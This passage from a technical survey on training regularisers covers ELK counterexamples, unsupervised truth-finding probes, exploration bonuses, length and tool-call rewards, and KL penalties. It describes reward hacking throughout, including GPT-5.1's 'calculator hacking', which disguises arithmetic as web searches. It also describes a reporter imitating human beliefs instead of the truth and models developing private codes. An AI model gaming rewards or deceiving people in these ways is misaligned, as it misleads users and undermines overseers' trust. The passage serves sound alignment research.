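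The counterexample is that the reporter and the second model can develop a private code. The reporter can encode information in features of its answers that don't change what they mean to a person, and this may help the second model more than the truth would. Entrants responded by limiting such features and requiring answers to different questions to be consistent. These restrictions make a code harder to compute, but they may not eliminate it. The footage leaves many facts open, including whether tampering has occurred, so the reporter could encode information in its choice among consistent stories. The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that a reporter could do this efficiently. It considered this a substantial extra assumption, so it gave these proposals prizes.

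### Continuity, selective reading and compression

One winning entry penalised a reporter for giving very different answers when the predictor's states were very similar. For example, in a series of robberies, a thief might put a screen showing false footage in front of the camera, faster each time. At first the camera catches the screen going up, but eventually the screen goes up between two frames and the footage looks normal. The human simulator reports a theft until that point, then suddenly reports that the diamond is safe. The honest reporter's answers hardly change, so it largely avoids the penalty.

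This assumes that similar states describe similar worlds. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes the state but greatly changes the world it describes, so the honest reporter's answers must change abruptly. One attempted fix is to require the predictor to use a more continuous representation. But small changes in the world can also have large effects, as when a slight change in a ball's momentum greatly changes where it lands a few seconds later, so this requirement may not favour honesty.

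Other entrants tried to limit which activations the reporter reads. The human simulator needs to know what the camera shows, while the honest reporter needs the intermediate results that explain the footage. A penalty on the number of activations read might therefore favour honesty. The counterexample depends on how the reporter's access works:

- If the reporter can choose what to read for each scene, it sometimes needs fewer activations to work out what a person will believe than to work out what is true.
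- If the designer fixes a small set in advance, the honest reporter may fail, because the predictor might store the same kind of fact in different places in different scenes.
- If the designer hides activations at random, the subsets that allow honest answers may usually allow human simulation too.

To illustrate the last case, suppose each activation has a 90 per cent chance of remaining visible. An honest reporter that depends on 50 particular activations has all of them about 0.5 per cent of the time, while a human simulator that depends on two others has both 81 per cent of the time. The simulator also has both of its activations in about four in five of the rare subsets that contain all 50 of the honest reporter's.

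Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer won a prize for a proposal to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compressed version should contain enough to answer many questions but not to reconstruct the footage. The designer hopes that a reporter that can't reconstruct the footage will struggle to predict what a person would believe. However, the compressor could run the human simulation itself and store only the resulting answers. This would compress the state very well, because it discards everything that means nothing to a person. The Alignment Research Center concedes that this may take too much computation, since the simplest version has to enumerate every possible world. It expects that in practice the best compressor would be honest in some places and imitate people in others.

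### What a counterexample establishes

In these arguments, a "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a world in which it fails. That world only has to be plausible, not probable. Christiano and colleagues assume, for example, that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of linked events and their probabilities. They accept that a real predictor would be messier, but see no reason why a method that works on a messy predictor should fail on this tidy one.

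The contest rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* list the other assumptions, which are that translating the predictor's state may be arbitrarily complex, while simulating a person is much easier, and that some tampering leaves no trace people could ever find and has nothing recognisable in common with the kinds they can detect. Under these assumptions, the counterexamples show that a regulariser doesn't guarantee honesty. They don't show how often training would go wrong, and the rules say that such situations "may or may not come up in practice".

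The counterexamples also differ in strength. The random-seed reporter needs no assumptions beyond the listed ones, and anyone can check the arithmetic of the 100 scenes. The compressor that simulates people might be impossible to build. A designer therefore has more reason to abandon a bonus for variety than compression. The rules also require anyone who proposes a regulariser to have in mind at least one concrete case that meets all the conditions and in which the regulariser favours the honest reporter. This exercise is useful for other penalties too.

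### Descriptions rewarded for their use to a second model

Researchers at Anthropic have since built something close to the usefulness proposal. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one model to describe a language model's activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The describing model's reward rises as the reconstruction error falls. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the approach is indirect because nobody can check a description directly without knowing what the activation encodes, and nobody knows that.

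Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that this objective doesn't require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. They keep the text readable by first training both models on summaries written by Claude, Anthropic's language model, and by penalising drift from that starting point.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tests whether the reward favours true descriptions. The experimenters trained one pair of models in the usual way and another starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. They then asked Claude to judge the claims about 1,000 new texts.

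| Starting descriptions | Variance of activations explained after training | Plausible claims before reward training | Plausible claims after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The reward barely distinguished the two, but it did remove useless text. When the experimenters added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, training eliminated it within the first 100 of about 780 steps. A constant sentence gives no information about the activation and uses up space in a description of limited length, but a false statement that varies with the input can still help identify it.

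Even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and a pair trained on only the final paragraph of each description explained 67 per cent of the variance, so the models need not have invented an elaborate code. The experiment used a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and little data. For the larger Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers found that 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were right, but only 24 per cent of claims about details.

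The descriptions can still reveal knowledge that is otherwise hard to get. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to identify a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, the model was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself.

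All of their test scores rose during the first 100 steps of training. After that, the scores for identifying historical periods and mathematical techniques fell, although the reconstruction reward kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful for reconstruction displaced information useful to a reader, and they point out that copying the original text would satisfy the objective. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, also found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported details. They propose rewarding a description for how well it identifies the whole range of activations compatible with it, instead of a single activation.

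Bazzani and Mossing tried a more direct fix. They used a judge model to reward true claims and penalise false ones wherever the text allowed a check. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because a description with few specific claims contains few errors. Applying it only in the last 50 steps substantially improved accuracy without making most other scores meaningfully worse.

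### Looking for truth through consistency

Another approach leaves the language model alone and searches its activations for a feature that behaves like truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which uses yes-or-no questions but no answers. For each question, they feed the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No". A small classifier, called a probe, converts the activations for each version into a probability that it is true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, the loss for one question is

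L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first part, the consistency loss, is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, as they should. A probe that always answers 0.5 also makes this loss zero, so Burns and colleagues added the second part, the confidence loss, to exclude that degenerate solution.

| Probe | p⁺ and p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
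|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always undecided | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Rejects both versions | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best constant answer | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Correct answer is "Yes", and the probe knows it | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct answer is "No", but the probe prefers "Yes" | 1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The confidence loss discourages constant answers, none of which gets a loss below 0.20. But the last two rows have the same loss because the formula does not depend on the correct answer.

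Let h be any property of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an odd number of letters. If p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h, the probe gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, and the consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence loss is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always 0. For 1,000 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign the answers, all with zero loss.

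Burns and colleagues knew that other features could satisfy the loss, but expected few in a language model to do so. Their results gave this some support. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS had an accuracy of 71.2 per cent. Asking the model directly and adjusting its answers to a 50/50 split gave 67.2 per cent, and a probe trained on correct answers gave 83.7 per cent. When they placed wrongly answered questions before the real one, the direct accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but CCS stayed above 82 per cent.

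These tests used equal numbers of each answer. The loss also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate. A user without labels would need another way to choose between the readings.

### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved the result about arbitrary properties and also showed that any probe can be converted into one that gives any chosen set of answers at the same loss. The conversion uses a continuous version of exclusive-or, the operation that disguises a constant gate in a circuit. Wherever the old probe and the chosen answer disagree, it replaces each probability with one minus its value, which leaves the consistency loss unchanged. The proof uses a symmetrical version of the confidence loss because the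 original favours low probabilities. That preference is also why the best constant answer in the table is 0.4 and not 0.5.

Neither theorem shows that CCS will find a bad probe. The probe is a simple linear function of the activations, so it can't compute most of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ assignments. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the probe learns in practice, using 50 random starts for each method.

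In one experiment, researchers asked the language model Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive, adding the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them instead separated the prompts perfectly by the added word. Principal component analysis (PCA) and k-means clustering, two standard methods that don't use the consistency loss, also mostly detected the added word. In a more realistic version, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice on whether the review was positive or negative. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment.

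In a subtler experiment, the prompt included no opinion on the final question. The model had to identify the topic of a text, and earlier examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice and got the company texts wrong, while the rest got them right, even though the probes differed only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means usually found the correct topic.

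The probes had learned simple features that were more prominent in the activations than the truth, not elaborate hashes. The feature may not even have represented Alice's beliefs, since a probe could succeed by checking whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist with stricter consistency tests, because representing what other people believe is useful to a language model, and those beliefs can be consistent too.

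Part of the problem is how CCS prepares the activations. It subtracts each group's average activation to remove the obvious difference between "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that the next most prominent feature may not be knowledge. Its fix is to cluster similar pairs of activations first and normalise each cluster separately, so that features such as "Banana" and "Shed" have less influence.

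### Labels that predict one another

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) replaces the small probe with the language model's own judgement of which labels belong together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of labels D that maximises

U(D) = α P(D) − I(D)

P(D) measures mutual predictability. The model predicts each example's label from all the other labelled examples, and P(D) sums the log probabilities of the chosen labels. I(D) counts logical contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

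Mutual predictability depends on which example has which label, so it isn't a marginal statistic. If the labels are scrambled, the model can't use the other labels to predict a missing one. But giving every example the same label also makes prediction easy, so this term by itself rewards collapse.

The contradiction count is meant to prevent that. When the task is to compare two responses, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" must get different labels, which rules out a constant labelling. For mathematics and factual questions, two different answers can't both be labelled true. Taken literally, this rule forbids labelling everything true but still allows labelling everything false.

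The balance between the terms also matters. With α at its usual starting value of 50, raising the probability of one label from 50 to 53 per cent adds 2.9 to the score, while one contradiction subtracts 2 if the sum counts each pair in both orders. This helps explain why Wen and colleagues found many contradictions when they relied on the score alone. They added a step that repairs contradictions directly as the search adds labels.

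Without the consistency rules, collapse was rare on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions) but almost always happened on Alpaca (comparisons between responses). With the rules, the results were much better than CCS's. The table shows accuracy on test questions. The supplied labels are the benchmarks' reference labels, except for Alpaca, where they come from individual human annotators.

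| Task | Training on supplied labels | ICM | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Comparing responses (Alpaca) | 65.5% | 68.0% | 53.0% |
| Guessing a blogger's gender | 80.5% | 79.7% | – |

People scored only about 60 per cent on the last task, so ICM drew out an ability that human labels would have hidden. Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a reward model, and then an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, although it did worse on mathematics and coding.

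One task was designed to make ICM fail. The preferred poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but the instructions asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Labels based on mentions of the sun would have been perfectly consistent and easy to predict from one another, but nothing led the search to them, since the model doesn't associate the sun with quality.

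*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that fits this failure. It treats coherence as a regulariser that favours labels the pretrained model can describe briefly, and proves that training with it succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that produced the correct data. The pretrained model then supplies the information that the missing labels would have provided. If the model can describe some other concept more briefly than the one the designer wants, coherence can favour the wrong concept.

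### Tests with more realistic distractions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks are too easy for these methods. In these benchmarks, truth is often the most prominent feature, the answers are evenly balanced, and every question has an answer. They built datasets without these advantages. Instead of ICM, they ran a related method that takes less compute and that earlier work had found to be about as accurate. It repeatedly feeds the model's own labels back to it as examples. They also tested CCS, PCA, and probes trained on easy, labelled questions about which of two numbers is larger.

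Adding a character's agreement to one of two mathematical solutions reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually reduced it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. For a collection of political statements, the prompts were about whether each statement was factually correct, but nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts, except for a group of methods that combined many PCA probes. On a set of online comments, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as the sexual content they were meant to detect, but the relative of ICM did not.

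Rare events caused a different problem. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could separate malicious computer commands from safe ones after training on sets that were 99 or 100 per cent safe commands. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random safe example above a random malicious one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Only the probe trained on easy questions exceeded 0.75. It reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The same difficulty would arise with a vault that is rarely robbed.

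The methods were also too confident about questions with no factual answer. On a mix of mathematical solutions and political value judgements, some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80 per cent of the time, but they gave the value judgements scores almost as extreme as those for the mathematics. A user who took extreme scores as a sign of knowledge would therefore trust the methods on questions with no right answer.

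Canavan and colleagues tried combining several unsupervised probes, and adding labelled easy questions to the consistency loss. Both methods helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. They could tell because they had held back correct answers for the test. Someone using these methods on questions beyond human ability would not have those answers.

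## Bonuses for exploring, varying and using tools

An agent that gets a reward only for scoring a goal or solving a hard problem may never succeed by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add bonuses for behaviour that usually comes before success, such as reaching new places, trying different approaches or looking things up. These bonuses fail when the agent finds an easy way to earn them without getting closer to success.

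### Paying a robot to touch the ball

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a simulated soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for touching the ball, because possession matters in soccer. The robot learned to stay next to the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible. They also described a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards its destination but not penalised for moving away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles near the start.

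Suppose a goal earns 10 points and ends the match, each touch of the ball earns 1 point, and the robot has time for 50 touches. Three touches and a goal earn 13 points, but vibrating against the ball for the whole match earns 50. The designer could reduce the bonus to b points per touch. Scoring then earns more than vibrating if 10 + 3b > 50b, so b must be below about 0.21. If the match lasts twice as long, b must be below about 0.10. A safe bonus thus depends on how long the robot can keep vibrating, and it may be too small to guide learning.

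Ng and colleagues proposed a different repair, called potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays the agent for changes in potential. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

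Σₜ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the designer sets the potential at the end of the episode to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the episode started, so the bonus changes every policy's expected total by the same amount and leaves their ranking alone.

For the soccer robot, let the potential be 1 while the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. With no discounting (γ = 1), each touch adds 1 point and each release subtracts 1, so a loop of touching and releasing adds up to zero.

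| Behaviour | Points with a bonus per touch | Points with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| 50 touches, no goal | 50 | 0 |
| Three touches and a goal | 13 | 10 |

The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the shaped reward is also the best under the original one. Ng and colleagues also proved that if a bonus for moving between states doesn't have this form, it changes the best policy for some combination of environment and main reward.

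The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. A badly chosen potential leads the agent towards the wrong states at first, and a half-trained agent may still behave strangely. Shaping also doesn't correct a main reward that is wrong. The designer also has to set the potential to zero at the end of the episode. Otherwise, if the match stops while the robot is touching the ball, the robot keeps a point for being there.

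### Noisy screens and barely different poses

A curiosity bonus rewards an agent for observations that it predicts badly. The designer hopes that the agent will seek out places it doesn't yet understand and move on once it can predict them. But an agent can never learn to predict random noise, so it can keep earning the bonus by watching a screen that shows noise.

Suppose the first visit to a room gives an agent 1 point and each later visit gives half as much as the one before. The room then gives less than 2 points in total, however often the agent returns. A hundred such rooms give less than 200 points, while an agent watching a noisy screen that gives 1 point per look gets 1,000 points in 1,000 steps. Yuri Burda and colleagues tested this problem in 2018 by adding a noisy television to a simulated maze. The television drastically slowed learning, although some agents still learned to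 reach the goal after long training.

Later that year, Burda and colleagues proposed random network distillation, in which the agent instead predicts the output of a fixed, randomly initialised network that takes the current observation as input. The same observation always gives the same output, so the agent can in principle learn the target, and randomness in the next observation no longer earns a bonus by itself. The agent may still earn some bonus by watching a screen that never repeats a picture, because each picture is new.

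Designers have also paid agents for acquiring a varied set of skills. In *Diversity Is All You Need* (DIAYN, 2018), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues gave an agent a randomly chosen skill number z and trained a second network to guess the number from the agent's state s. The bonus was

ln q(z|s) − ln p(z)

where q(z|s) is the probability that the second network gives to the correct skill, and p(z) is the probability of choosing that skill in the first place. With 50 equally likely skills, the bonus can't exceed ln 50, or about 3.9 per step.

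DIAYN found some impressive skills, including ways of running and flipping. But an agent can also earn the maximum bonus by standing still in 50 slightly different poses. If the poses differ by one degree at the elbow and the simulator has no noise, the second network can learn to tell them apart perfectly. Running in 50 directions is harder to learn and earns no more, because the bonus estimates mutual information, which doesn't depend on how far apart the states are.

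Seohong Park and colleagues diagnosed this preference for static skills in 2022 and tied the bonus to distance. Their method represents each skill as a direction z and pays

(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

where φ is a learned map that may not place two states further apart than they really are. As with potential-based shaping, the payments over an episode cancel except at the ends, leaving (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)) · z. If z has length 1, the total can't exceed the distance between the first and last states, so small changes of pose earn little and vibrating earns nothing. Unlike the soccer bonus, this one deliberately keeps the final term, because the designer wants the agent to end up somewhere else. The choice of distance is then another proxy, since the agent can favour whichever measurements are easiest to change by large amounts.

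### Longer reasoning and repeated text

Many language models write reasoning, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. Longer chains often accompany better answers to hard questions, so length is a tempting proxy for effort.

A simple length bonus gives the model 1 point per token (a word or part of a word). In terms of shaping, the bonus equals the change in a potential that counts the tokens so far. This is risky because the model keeps the points when it stops writing, so it has a lasting reason to write more. If the points were subtracted at the end, a 1,000-token response would gain 1,000 points during writing and then lose them all, removing that reason.

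In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) first gave two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters 1 point for each correct mathematical answer, regardless of length. The models' chains of thought grew until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell. To control the growth, the researchers made the reward depend on length. A correct answer earned more if its chain of thought was short, but a wrong answer lost less if its chain was long, to encourage the model to keep thinking about questions it couldn't yet solve.

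The reward follows half a cosine wave from its value at zero length to its value at the length limit. For example, it might fall from 2 to 1 as a correct answer gets longer, and rise from −10 to 0 as a wrong answer gets longer.

| Answer | Reward at half the limit | Reward at three-quarters of the limit | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.50 | 1.15 | −0.35 |
| Wrong | −5.00 | −1.46 | +3.54 |

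With these values, padding an answer from half the limit to three-quarters raises the expected reward whenever the model has less than about a 91 per cent chance of being right. The increase is larger for harder questions.

The new reward stabilised training and improved test results, but after enough training the model began to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. Repetition increased when training accuracy was low, as expected from the table.

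Their fix was to penalise repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The penalty worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens instead of spreading it over the whole response, presumably because this showed the model which tokens to avoid. It improved test results and shortened the reasoning. Yeo and colleagues add that a stronger length incentive needs a stronger repetition penalty, so the two weights have to be set together.

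*Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical reasoning model, reports the same behaviour and a similar fix. It penalises responses that have too few different three-word sequences relative to the total. *Gazal-R1* says this ensures that extra length adds meaningful content, but the penalty measures only repetition. If a model repeats a sentence of 12 different words ten times, about 90 per cent of the three-word sequences are repeats. If it writes 120 words chosen at random from a large vocabulary, almost none are, so the penalty misses this padding, which is closer to a hash-like solution. The main reward has to discourage it, and may not do so on questions the model can't answer.

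Length rewards don't always lead to repetition. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) trained a model on mathematical problems using only the format and length of its responses, without the correct answers. The researchers measured the longest repeated passage in each response. Repetition was high at the start, mainly because the model kept repeating the command that marks a final answer. It dropped sharply after 15 training steps and stayed low. A model trained on correctness followed the same pattern. This is good evidence that the model didn't earn the length reward by copying text, but the measure would miss padding that restates the same point in new words.

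### Variety without new ideas

A model that always tries the same approach can't discover a better one. Designers therefore often add an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over several choices. Like the entropy penalties on labels, the bonus depends on the probabilities and not on what the choices mean.

Suppose a problem has two good proofs. A model that gives each proof half the time, with fixed wording, has an entropy of 1 bit. A second model always gives the same proof but makes ten independent choices between pairs of equally likely synonyms, so it can produce 1,024 different texts and has an entropy of 10 bits. The second model gets ten times the entropy bonus without ever trying the other proof.

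A designer could compare final answers instead of wording, but the bonus would then reward mistakes on questions that the model could get right every time. If a question has only one correct answer and the model gives four different answers in four attempts, at least three are wrong.

Rewarding a lively style can have a similarly superficial result. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures to training for its "Nerdy" personality. The reward was meant to encourage playful writing, but some of the high-scoring responses mentioned creatures, and training made these mentions more frequent. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that the Nerdy personality produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so its average response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average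 response from the other personalities.

The habit also spread to settings where the reward didn't apply. OpenAI used some of the model's own responses as examples in later training, which strengthened the habit. The company withdrew the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5's training had already begun by then, so OpenAI instructed its coding tool Codex not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant. Removing a faulty bonus leaves its effects in data the model has already produced.

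### Tool calls that don't help

Language models can call tools, such as a calculator or a search engine. The designer wants a model to use a tool when it helps, but a program can check much more easily whether the model made a call than whether the call helped.

*S1-VL* (2026) describes a model that answers scientific questions about images and can use tools to process them, for example by cropping. In an early version, the tool reward gave full marks to a response with no tool calls. Using tools also triggered an extra check on whether the cropped image had come out correctly, so a response without tools was more likely to score well on another part of the reward. The model stopped using tools. The researchers then added a fixed bonus for any response with at least one tool call. Training became more stable, and the model no longer learned to avoid tools.

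That solved the problem, but the new bonus also rewards pointless tool calls. Cropping an empty corner earns the same bonus as cropping the relevant part of a graph, so other parts of the reward, such as the one for correct answers, have to favour the useful crop.

*ARCHER* (2026) trains small language models to use a calculator, and compares each attempt with a reference solution that shows whether the calculator is needed. When the calculator is needed, the model gets a reward of 0.2 for making a call, 0.2 for pairing its calls with results, and 0.6 for results that match what the calculator would return. When it isn't needed, the reward is 1 for making no calls and 0.8 for making any.

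This discourages unnecessary calls, which a flat bonus can't do, but the deduction is the same for one useless call as for fifty. When the calculator is needed, the published criteria cover whether the model used it correctly, not whether the calculation was relevant, so a model that correctly worked out 1 + 1 would seem to qualify for the full tool reward. *ARCHER* separately rewards the right final answer, which such a call wouldn't help the model reach.

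### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, also made useless tool calls. It sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. When a user asked a question that required current information, for instance, the model might send the browser arithmetic. OpenAI named this calculator hacking and attributed it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The reward was meant to encourage answers based on evidence from the web, but sending arithmetic to the browser also counted as using the tool.

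*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) likewise describes the model as having learned to invoke search superficially. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists this as a deceptive behaviour, under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The deception matters more than the wasted call because a person who believes the model searched may trust its answer more.

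According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour the company measured across four successive models. GPT-5.4 fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 turns, which implies that the rate of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was above 322. Calculator hacking fell to 11.0 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.2, then rose to 35.2 in GPT-5.4.

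These figures come from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues studied whether OpenAI could have found such problems before release. They took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then wrote the next response. An automated audit searched these responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Another model, which could read the reasoning as well as the answer, estimated how often each known kind occurred.

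They found that the audit would have detected calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in ChatGPT over the period, so they treat the result as limited evidence that the audit is sensitive enough. The problem can also be found without private data. When Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.1 continue conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, calculator hacking appeared at a rate similar to that in actual use.

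Estimating the rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns before seeing the real figure, which was about 21 times higher. This was their largest error among 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They attribute it mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product, including a different system for generating responses, which they have since changed. Tools make such differences more likely because their results depend on things outside the conversation. A designer who tests a tool bonus in a simplified environment could therefore identify the low-effort behaviour but badly underestimate how common it will be.

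### Penalising distance from a base model

Designers who can't anticipate every cheap behaviour often limit how far training can change a model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model on scores from a reward model, a network that has learned to predict people's preferences. The scores are only a proxy for quality, so the objective usually includes a penalty for straying from the base model, the model as it was before this training:

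E[U] − β D(P‖Q), with D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Here U is the proxy reward, Q(x) and P(x) are the probabilities that the base model and the trained model give to response x, and β is the penalty weight. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models behave identically. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Designers hope that a model with a low divergence will keep producing responses that the reward model can score reliably.

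Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this hope can fail if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of exceeding a score t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. For any such distribution, there is a policy with an expected proxy reward as high as you like and a divergence from the base model as close to zero as you like. They construct it by moving a little probability onto extremely high scores. Such scores are rare under the base model, but in a heavy-tailed distribution they aren't rare enough for the penalty to outweigh the gain.

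For example, suppose the base model's chance of a score above t is 1/t², so its average score is 2. Scores above one million then have a probability of q = 10⁻¹². Raise this to p = 0.001 and scale down the probability of everything else to match. The average score rises by at least about 1,000, since one response in a thousand now scores over a million. The divergence is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 = 0.0197 nats

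Even with β = 1,000, the penalty would be only about 20. Higher thresholds give a larger gain for a smaller divergence.

| Threshold t | Base chance of exceeding t | New chance | Gain in average proxy reward | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻³ | At least about 1,000 | 0.020 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | At least about 10,000 | 0.00029 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | At least about 100,000 | 0.0000038 |

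The gain may not include any real improvement. The proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the reward model's error. If the enormous scores come from X, the trained model in the first row answers as before 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise produces text that the reward model vastly overrates. Kwa and colleagues prove that when V is light-tailed, the average of V approaches the base model's level as the divergence shrinks to zero. They call huge proxy reward with no real gain "catastrophic Goodhart".

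With light tails, the penalty is far more effective. If the base model's chance of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ instead of 1/t², putting a probability of 0.001 on scores above one million requires a divergence of about 1,000 nats. A divergence of 0.0197 nats can then raise the average score by at most about 0.21. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if X and V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

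Their tests suggest that current reward models may be less prone to this problem. They examined two, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. A search for text with unusually high scores found none that the penalty would fail to discourage. Producing the best result 1 per cent of the time would incur a penalty of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so it can't exclude more extreme cases.

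Independence is a bigger concern, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. They give an example in which true quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses whose quality is within 1 of the average and is zero for all others. The tails are light and the error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from responses of near-average quality with large positive errors, so selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving quality. Such dependence could explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that quality eventually fell under optimisation even though the reward models in these tests looked light-tailed.

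The theorem for heavy tails shows that a bad policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think the proxy reward and the divergence would more likely both grow during training, which leaves room for real improvement. They expect worse results if the designer fixes the divergence at a target value, because the model can then raise its score most easily by making rare errors more extreme and sacrificing quality elsewhere.

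Capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case. If no outcome can score more than 10, shifting 0.001 of probability to the highest-scoring one adds at most about 0.01 to the average. But a cap can distort the goal when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to stop a loss from growing once it passed the cap.

### Stopping before the proxy turns harmful

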